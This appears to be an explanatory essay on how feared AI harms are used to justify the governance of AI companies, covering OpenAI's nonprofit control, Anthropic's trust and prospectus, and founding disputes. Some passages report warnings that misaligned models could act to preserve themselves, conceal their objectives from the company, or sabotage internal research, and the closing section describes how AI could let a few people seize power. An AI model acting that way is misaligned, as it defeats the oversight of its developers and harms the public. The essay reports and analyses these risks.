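# How feared harms from advanced AI are used to justify the way AI companies are governed

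## How can a feared harm justify a company's legal structure?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Shareholders choose the directors of most technology companies, but two of the leading frontier developers give others much of that power. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the commercial company's directors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of the board. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) trace both structures to the worry that a developer concerned only with profit will make unsafe choices whenever they are more profitable.

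The harms that people fear from AI range from lost jobs and misinformation to human extinction. Anyone who uses one of these harms to justify a company's legal structure must support two claims. The first is a threat model, which describes who or what would cause the harm, by what steps, and how bad it would be. The second is that the company's governance structure would help prevent or limit the harm. This structure is the legal arrangement that determines who chooses the directors, what they must weigh, and who may overrule them. A reader can accept the threat model and still doubt that a trust or a nonprofit would help.

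### Whom directors answer to

A company's board of directors picks the chief executive and oversees the managers. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove them. They can also sue directors for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the interest of those they serve. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic relied on these mechanisms to justify its trust when it announced it in September 2023. It argued that lawyers may disagree about whether directors are free to consider the general public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, so directors are under pressure to serve only shareholders' financial interests.

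Founders often loosen that control by keeping shares with extra votes. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Even directors who answer only to shareholders have some room for caution. Under the business judgment rule, American courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make carefully and without a conflict of interest, and a board that delays a risky product can usually describe the delay as good for the company in the long run. Directors have less room when a buyer offers a great deal of money for the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the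 valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control it, a rule lawyers call the nondistribution constraint. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose and usually choose their own successors. Typically only those directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the duties, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) explains. Nobody therefore has a shareholder's reason to watch the managers, and Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, treat it as a puzzle that nonprofit businesses thrive anyway.

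A pure nonprofit also cannot sell shares, which makes it hard to raise the money that AI development requires. The usual solution is to put a nonprofit or charitable trust in control of a for-profit company that can sell them. The brewer Carlsberg and the chocolate maker Hershey both work this way. According to figures that Hwang and Lund cite, roughly 1,400 such foundations account for 5–10% of economic activity in Denmark. McDonnell and Rozenshtein read the research on these firms as mixed but fairly positive. The firms generally match ordinary companies on profit, often while taking somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on how well they avoid harming society, and companies such as breweries don't have to decide whether to give up billions to avert a small chance of catastrophe.

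A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders like an ordinary company, but its directors have a broader duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The means of enforcing this duty are much weaker than the duty itself. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, not the other people affected, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it only has to report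 to its stockholders, and the board chooses the standards for measuring progress.

Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) are safe from a lawsuit if they hold back a dangerous model, and almost always if they release it. Anthropic, itself a PBC, concedes that the form gives directors legal latitude without making them accountable to anyone new.

The last legal form is the purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Under the Delaware Code, an "enforcer" holds the trustees to that goal, and a court appoints the enforcer if the trust's terms don't name one. Someone with only a general public interest in the goal has no standing to ask the court for an enforcer.

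A trust like this has no power over a company until it holds voting shares. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares that carries votes for directors but almost no claim on profits. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026), the trust could fill four of the seven board seats, one of them vacant, by October 2026. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside counsel, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders may enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift* rightly calls this curious. Stockholders might well sue trustees who lose them money, but they have little reason to sue trustees who approve a profitable but unsafe strategy.

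None of these forms gives a vote to the people an AI disaster would hurt. The closest thing those people have to a representative is the attorney general who oversees a nonprofit.

### The externality argument

Anthropic's case for its trust starts with externalities, the economists' term for costs or benefits that fall on people who are not party to a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can demand prices and terms that reflect their costs. The general public has no such dealings and cannot charge for the damage. The ordinary rules make directors accountable only to stockholders, which serves the public worse as the harm to outsiders grows. Anthropic expects AI's externalities to be perhaps the largest ever, ranging from national security risks and economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole.

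The case for a special board also depends heavily on the premise that law is not yet enough to prevent these harms. Factories, banks and weapons makers also do serious harm to outsiders, and society mostly deals with them through law, without putting trustees on their boards. Anthropic argues that AI has moved too fast for laws and social norms to catch up. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add reasons why they might stay behind: regulators know less than the companies do, developers can move abroad, and governments that want AI for military use may not wish to restrain it. But the premise is about present conditions, and each effective new law weakens the case for a special board.

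Anthropic thinks that profit and public benefit usually go together, and it expects the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy. The trust is for extreme events, such as a choice between testing a model carefully for catastrophic risk and getting to market first.

The argument gives a reason to distrust directors whom only shareholders can reward or remove, but not yet a reason to trust whoever replaces them. Externalities can also be benefits, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a board that never hears from investors might hold back much good. McDonnell and Rozenshtein count excess caution among the drawbacks of the nonprofit form.

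### Two older theories

In 1980, long before anyone applied these ideas to AI, the law professor Henry Hansmann proposed what became the leading economic explanation of nonprofit business. Buyers of some services cannot judge what they are getting, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. An emergency patient, for example, cannot shop around for a hospital or check the treatment. A for-profit hospital could cut corners and pass the savings to its owners, but a nonprofit has no owners, so the patient has more reason to trust it.

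Criticism has somewhat weakened contract-failure theory, but the theory seems easy to apply to AI. Users cannot inspect a model for dangerous abilities or find out whether its developer rushed the tests, and a developer whose controllers gain nothing from rushing should be easier to believe. Against the theory, Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits control breweries and furniture makers, whose customers can judge the product well. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Managers who cannot pocket profits still have a motive to cheat, because poor quality saves effort as well as money. An untrustworthy provider can also adopt the nonprofit form at least as easily as an honest one, so the form does not signal honesty. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, argued that contract failure applies to donors and not customers. That version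 fits OpenAI's first years fairly well, when it relied on donations from people who could not easily check what their money bought.

Contract failure can explain why a buyer or a donor would prefer a nonprofit. The largest harms, though, concern bystanders, who neither buy from the company nor donate to it, and so have no supplier to choose.

The bystander's problem is closer to the one described in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986). People are judgment-proof if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. A person with $30,000 who does $100,000 of damage loses only $30,000, and so has no financial reason to care about the other $70,000. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility cannot lose more than it has. It may also spend too little on safety once the plant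 is built.

A simple model shows the second of those effects. Let *x* be the firm's spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident (which falls as *x* rises), *L* the loss from an accident and *A* the firm's assets. Society does best if the firm minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But a risk-neutral firm that is liable for every accident, up to the limit of its assets, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A*. When *A* is smaller than *L*, the firm spends too little on care, and one more dollar would still prevent *L*/*A* dollars of expected harm. If the firm's assets are worth a two-hundredth of the loss it could cause, it passes up precautions that would prevent nearly $200 of expected harm for each dollar spent.

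Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing and so has a stronger reason to meet the standard. A later model in Shavell (2005) is about individuals, but Shavell expects many, though not all, of its conclusions to apply to firms.

### A release decision in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A firm worth $50 billion can release a new model now and gain $2 billion, or hold it back and gain nothing. Releasing it carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion in harm. If that happened, courts would take everything the firm has.

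Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $10 trillion, which is $10 billion, or five times the $2 billion gain. The firm cannot lose more than its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million. Directors who consider only shareholders see an expected profit of $1.95 billion and release the model. A negligence rule would not stop them, since due care means giving up $2 billion to avoid an expected liability of $50 million.

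In the example, a release is worthwhile for shareholders if the chance of disaster is below 4% ($2 billion divided by $50 billion), but for society only if it is below 0.02%. Between those two figures, shareholders gain from a release that costs the world more than it brings in, even though nobody is reckless or disputes the odds.

| Quantity | Invented figure | Effect of a new governance structure |
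|---|---|---|
| Harm if the disaster happens | $10 trillion | None |
| Chance of disaster after release | 0.1% | None, though new directors may estimate it differently |
| Most that the firm can lose | $50 billion | None |
| Gain from releasing now | $2 billion | None on the total; a cap on profits changes who receives it |
| Weight that directors give to the $9.95 billion of expected loss that falls on outsiders | Zero | Can raise it |

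A nonprofit parent, a PBC charter and a trust all work mainly through the last row. That may be enough, because directors would hold the model back if they counted a dollar of outsiders' losses as worth only about 20 cents of shareholders' money. But they also need an accurate estimate of the chance of disaster, which no legal form provides. Directors who put that chance at 0.01% would see an expected loss of $1 billion against a gain of $2 billion, and would release the model even if they gave outsiders' losses full weight. The example also leaves out the model's value to its users. If that were another $9 billion, releasing the model would benefit society overall.

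### Five steps from harm to structure

An argument that starts from a feared harm and ends at a legal structure has to establish all of the following:

1. The harm is credible.
2. A decision by the company can cause it.
3. Ordinary owners would decide badly.
4. The structure changes the decision.
5. The structure holds up under pressure and beats the alternatives.

Credibility is the easiest of these to fake with arithmetic. If the true chance of disaster in the example is below 0.02%, the release is right and a board that blocks it does damage. If the harm is $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the threshold drops to 0.002%, which is so small that it is hard to see what test could rule it out. Multiplying a huge loss by a guessed probability will justify nearly any precaution. A threat model is credible when it sets out plausible steps between the release and the disaster.

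A company may be unable to prevent a harm even when the harm is credible. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, the invented firm would lose $2 billion by holding back, and the world would still face the same 0.1% risk. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise this objection against both OpenAI and Anthropic, arguing that one laboratory's caution does nothing to reduce existential risk if its competitors carry on regardless.

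Ordinary owners do well enough in some cases. If the disaster in the example cost only $10 billion, the firm could pay for all of it. Its expected loss and society's would both be $10 million, and a trustee would have nothing to correct. Customers who bear a harm themselves can often take their business elsewhere, and by Anthropic's own reasoning the default rules work for them. The firm's size also matters. Ortutay writes of AI companies worth potentially trillions of dollars, and a firm worth more than $2 trillion would hold back the invented model for its shareholders' sake alone, provided that the gain stayed at $2 billion and that courts made it pay. The condition about courts is important because where victims cannot trace a harm to one company, or have no legal claim, the owners' expected loss is close to zero however rich the firm is.

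Owners might let a company risk a disaster even if it could kill them too. *Amoral Drift* draws on the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to explain why. In their account, shareholders act on their consciences only as far as they feel responsible for the outcome, and someone with a tiny fraction of the votes feels hardly responsible at all.

A PBC charter on its own is most likely to fail at changing the decision, since directors can satisfy it whichever way they decide. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes if public benefit turns costly. Changing who elects the directors goes further, but directors cannot run a company by themselves. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic kept shareholders from control and then gave equity to employees and suppliers of computing power, who want profit just as much and can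 cripple the business by leaving. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was reinstated within days. The chapter acknowledges that it is speculating about the employees' motives.

A structure that changes the decision must still be in force when the most money is at stake. Morley and colleagues describe a failsafe in Anthropic's structure that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. A structure must also work better than other remedies, which Shavell says include compulsory liability insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation and criminal penalties. Some of these can change the decision in cases where a new board cannot. If the invented firm had to insure against the whole $10 trillion, a fair premium would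 be $10 billion, and its directors would hold the model back to save money.

These remedies also have problems. An insurer with less than $10 trillion is judgment-proof too, and if it cannot observe how careful the firm is, full cover gives the firm less reason to take care. Safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would combine approaches, for instance by letting regulators appoint one or a few directors while keeping the rest of the law in force. Their greatest worry about special structures is that regulators will be reassured by them and supervise the company less than they should.

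## Which harms do the companies name, and which do they build structures around?

OpenAI has written about AI's harms in its Charter and mission statements, short documents in which it makes promises to the public. Anthropic discusses them in its October 2026 prospectus, which runs to more than 300 pages and is meant for people deciding whether to buy shares. The prospectus covers many more harms than the Charter does, but Anthropic has built no part of its legal structure specifically around most of them.

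### OpenAI's Charter and mission statements

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also worries that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. The Charter does not mention unemployment, misinformation or privacy.

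OpenAI's assist clause addresses the worry about a race. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes the clause in its account of OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival qualified, so the promise gives no one else power over the company.

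American nonprofits also state their mission every year on a public tax return. In early 2026 Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reported that OpenAI had changed its wording. The company used to say it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman signed the form in November 2025, weeks after OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a PBC. Fortune (2026) reported concern that the company would care less about safety as it sought more profit.

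The missing "safely" is weaker evidence for that concern than it looks. The new sentence is almost identical to the opening of the Charter's mission statement, which never contained the word. In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but it left that sentence off the tax return. The edit also didn't change anyone's powers. The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, remained a committee of the nonprofit's board.

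The other deletion, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," matters more to the argument about structure because it was OpenAI's reason for being a nonprofit. Without it, any company could adopt the mission, and a reader can no longer tell from it why ordinary owners should not be in charge.

### The harms in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first warn buyers about what could go wrong with their investment, in disclosures called risk factors. A harm to the world belongs among them only if it could also cost shareholders money. This is Chakravorti's main complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026).

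ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces the gravest warning, in which Anthropic tells investors of concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The danger would be greatest if people misused or weaponised the systems, or if the systems could replicate or ran with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic adds that AI systems could do harm at scale without human involvement because they are misaligned with human intentions, were given a wrongly specified objective, or act to preserve themselves.

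Anthropic also describes how this could begin inside the company. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that misaligned models could undermine that work, or introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems and into the training of later models. Anthropic might not notice, since its models have become better at concealing their objectives. Of all the threat models in the prospectus, this one depends most directly on the company's own decisions, because it requires no action by a customer or criminal and Anthropic alone decides how much of its research to hand over to its models.

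Misuse requires someone outside the company to use its models for harm. Attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection, and Anthropic thinks misuse in biology could be worse. It tells investors that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that people have got around its safeguards before.

Several warnings concern politics and the economy. Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, and that authoritarian governments could use it to build surveillance states. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, also reports warnings about the spread of dangerous misinformation, and Chakravorti reports warnings about job displacement.

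Anthropic also warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic is describing the judgment-proof problem, and this limit on what insurers can cover weakens the case for compulsory insurance as an alternative to a special board.

### Extraordinary or understated?

In the news article *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) called the warnings in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of IPO filings. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Ortutay counted 93 pages of them, compared with 38 in SpaceX's.

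Length is a poor measure of alarm, though, because many of those pages are about computing contracts, large customers and a legal fight with the Pentagon. A quantum-computing company, which few people think might end civilisation, came second in Mills's published word count, with 50,400 words.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint about the same document. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The central sentence does begin in the passive, with "Concerns have been raised", and Anthropic attributes those concerns to people inside and outside the company without adopting them or giving odds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been much blunter, and has put the chance that AI destroys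 humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. A few weeks before the filing, a researcher left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a colleague then put the odds of extinction above 10%.

Both readings of the prospectus are right, because it is extraordinary compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with what Anthropic's own people say. The second comparison matters more for governance. Directors who know only that some people are concerned have reason to commission a study, but if they believe there is a 10% chance of extinction, they have reason to accept almost any restraint that would lower it.

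Anthropic also had motives both to overstate and to understate the risks. Disclosing a risk makes it harder for investors who lose money to sue over it. But as Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". The risk factors are therefore better evidence of which harms the company has considered than of how likely it thinks they are.

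Some critics suspect a commercial motive as well. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors while racing to build the technology it warns about. The warnings did not scare investors away. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, and its shares ended their first day of trading, 19 November, 17% above the offer price. The buyers may not have believed the warnings, but the result would also follow from the externality argument, since a shareholder can lose only the price of the shares, however much everyone else loses.

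### Which harms have a device?

A structural device is any part of a company's governance meant to deal with a harm, such as a special board, a cap on profits or a binding promise. Anthropic's main device is general. Anthropic calls its public benefit corporation form consistent with its commitment to "safety and responsibility" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to help it balance its goals responsibly. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

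In the table, "none of its own" means the company has built no structure specifically for that harm, although the trust or OpenAI's nonprofit could address it.

| Harm | Who names it, and where | Structural device |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction or a similar catastrophe | Anthropic, prospectus | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic designed with extreme events in mind |
| Loss of control, including misaligned models in internal use | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
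| A race with too little time for safety | OpenAI, Charter; Anthropic, prospectus | OpenAI: assist clause. Anthropic: none of its own |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
| Concentrated power | OpenAI, Charter; Anthropic, prospectus | OpenAI: control by a nonprofit. Anthropic: none of its own |
| Concentrated wealth | Anthropic, prospectus | OpenAI: a cap on investors' profits until 2025, and now the nonprofit's shareholding. Anthropic: none of its own |
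| Lost jobs | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
| Misinformation | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
| Surveillance states | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |
| Damage beyond what insurers can cover | Anthropic, prospectus | None of its own |

A company is not always at fault for naming a harm without building a governance structure around it. A board that meets a few times a year cannot stop someone from asking a model how to write malware, so filters and monitoring suit that harm better. The lack of a structure is harder to justify for misaligned models used inside the company, because outsiders can't see that risk and managers who rely on the models to work faster have a reason to overlook it.

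Surveillance is an odd case, because Anthropic accepted a large loss over it even though the company's legal structure does not single out that harm. Anthropic rejected a condition that would have let the American government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. Nolan reports that President Trump then said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. A company's managers can evidently take a stand against a harm without a special structure, but they or their successors can change their minds.

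The devices are also built more around huge future harms than around harms that people already report. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam. It includes a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on AI. In its risk factors, Anthropic mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills. Many of the people suing OpenAI allege psychological manipulation, according to Claims Journal (2026), but OpenAI's Charter doesn't mention that harm. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else, which would inform those people but still not give them a vote.

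### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers name much the same harms. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, covers weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive the people overseeing them. Meta's 2025 framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The framework from xAI, which Elon Musk founded, also dates from 2025 and covers malicious use and loss of control. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the same 2023 sentence as Altman and Amodei, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.

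None of the three has a structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as a for-profit company and Google DeepMind as part of Google, also a for-profit company, in the company-structure indicator of its AI Safety Index. The Institute updated that indicator after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

The Institute also reports that Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It quietly gave up that status in May 2024, but still described itself as a benefit corporation in a lawsuit against OpenAI as late as May 2025. The Future of Life Institute itself still listed xAI as one in its July 2025 edition. A public benefit charter offers little protection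 if a company can drop it without a specialist watchdog noticing. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which listed on the stock market in June 2026 and where Musk holds about 84% of the votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

These five developers broadly agree on the first of the five steps, that the harms are credible, but their structures differ considerably. A feared harm is therefore not enough to settle a company's structure. The developers must disagree about a later step, either whether ordinary owners would decide badly or whether a special structure would do any better. The indicator cannot show who is right, since it records legal forms and not how companies behave.

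History also explains some of the difference. Google and Meta had public shareholders long before they wrote safety frameworks, and those shareholders would have had to give up power to a trust or a nonprofit. OpenAI and Anthropic could set their terms before most of their investors arrived. After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, its founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google DeepMind's ordinary corporate form is therefore poor evidence that its leaders thought such a form was safe. xAI is the stronger counterexample, because it started from scratch in 2023, took on a public benefit duty and gave it up 13 months later.

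## Does the fear of one group controlling AGI justify a nonprofit?

OpenAI's founders feared that Google would build AGI first and that a few people there would then control it. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a laboratory whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails that became public because Musk later sued OpenAI.

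### A nonprofit to beat Google

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The released emails contain plenty about DeepMind's talent and money but almost no evidence that it held such a philosophy.

Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was for five people to govern the new laboratory: Musk, himself, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Musk agreed. By November, the plan was for Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever to sit on a nonprofit's board and elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's consent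 to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk now said that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 in a statement that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and they argued that a laboratory with no need to earn a return could concentrate on doing good. A few months later, Greg Brockman, one of the founders, explained the reason for distributing AI broadly to a fact checker, saying that if many agents had roughly equal capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

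Sharing the research would have spread power in that way, but the founders did not intend to share it forever. In January 2016 someone warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Sutskever replied to Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant only that everyone should benefit from the results. Musk agreed. The plan therefore relied on a handful of directors to control a secret technology and use it well during the most dangerous period.

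The founders also had a more practical reason for choosing a nonprofit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and in his draft he acknowledged that the pay was low but "the goal and the structure are right". In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool, and he wanted OpenAI to remain a nonprofit partly to keep it.

### The 2017 fight over control

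By mid-2017 the founders had concluded that AGI needed far more computing power than they could afford. Sutskever thought the hardware would ultimately cost less than $10 billion, which was still a lot to ask of donors. Musk and the others agreed to create a for-profit company and then fell out over who would control it.

According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the role of chief executive. OpenAI published that account to defend itself in court and chose which messages to include, but an email from Musk supports much of it. In the email, dated 13 September 2017, he proposed that investors in the first round, which he would dominate, should appoint four directors, and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever should hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would change quickly as the board grew to 12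 or 16 people. On a board of 16, he would have a quarter of the votes.

The weak point was the rule that each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block a newcomer. Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's 2026 testimony that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Fortune (2026) also reports Altman's testimony that, when the co-founders asked what would happen to this control after Musk's death, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, so the email is better evidence than his testimony.

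On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when they could create a different structure.

They argued that nobody should have to rely on Musk's statement that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they did not accuse him of wanting to be a dictator. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

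The letter contains the best evidence in these emails for taking profit out of the decision, because it shows that the chance to get rich nearly led two people who worried a great deal about dictatorship to ignore it. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their choices, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

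Musk ended the talks within minutes and told them to leave or carry on as a nonprofit. Altman replied the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But Sutskever and Brockman had objected to Musk's control, not to the for-profit form. Five days before their letter, Musk had registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI, so the proposed company would have had a public purpose and could still have given him the control they feared. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes Brockman's notes from that November, which rank a benefit corporation with an "appropriate control structure" first among the founders' options and a well-funded nonprofit second.

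OpenAI stayed a nonprofit in 2017 because its founders could not agree on who should control a for-profit company. Musk left the board in February 2018, and a year later OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control.

### The Charter's clause on concentrated power

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter. In it, OpenAI already promised not to enable uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, and declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Musk replied that it sounded fine.

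The clause restricts what OpenAI may let people do with AI, so it might lead the company to refuse a dictator as a customer, but it would not stop one from emerging inside the company. The quarrel seven months earlier was about who would control OpenAI, yet the draft does not restrict this. It does not limit a chief executive's powers, set a minimum size for the board or give any outsider a veto. OpenAI also decides for itself when a concentration of power is undue.

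OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because advocating for safety would not be enough. It therefore responded to the danger that a few people would control AGI by trying to be among them. That can make sense if the alternative is a monopoly, since power is harder to abuse when two laboratories hold it than when one does. But this approach makes OpenAI's internal controls more important, and the Charter barely covers them.

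### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's managers had much the same fear about their own parent company. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that they did not think a single corporate entity should control the powerful AI they were researching. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). Google ended the talks in April 2021. These accounts all derive from one *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, that relied on unnamed people.

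DeepMind also sought an ethics and safety board from Google. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, describes co-founder Mustafa Suleyman as the leader most eager to press for one. Singh reports that when the talks failed, the job of reviewing DeepMind's work went to a board made up mostly of Google executives. Such a board might catch a reckless researcher, but it is badly placed to restrain Google.

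In April 2023 Google absorbed DeepMind further by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to avoid falling behind in the AI race (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Much of the pressure came from ChatGPT, so OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had founded to keep AGI out of Google's hands, helped increase Google's control over DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders had imagined as a possible dictator, stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become the unit's chairman.

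Google's refusal shows that managers who have sold their company can't get independence just by asking. But independence might not have spread power, because an independent DeepMind would also have been a single entity, and its managers would have had more control than before.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how someone who controlled AGI could come to rule, which Sutskever and Brockman did not. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. The paper argues that AI systems that outperform human experts could replace those people, so a ruler would no longer need their cooperation.

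Davidson and colleagues use an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies of a human-level AI worker.

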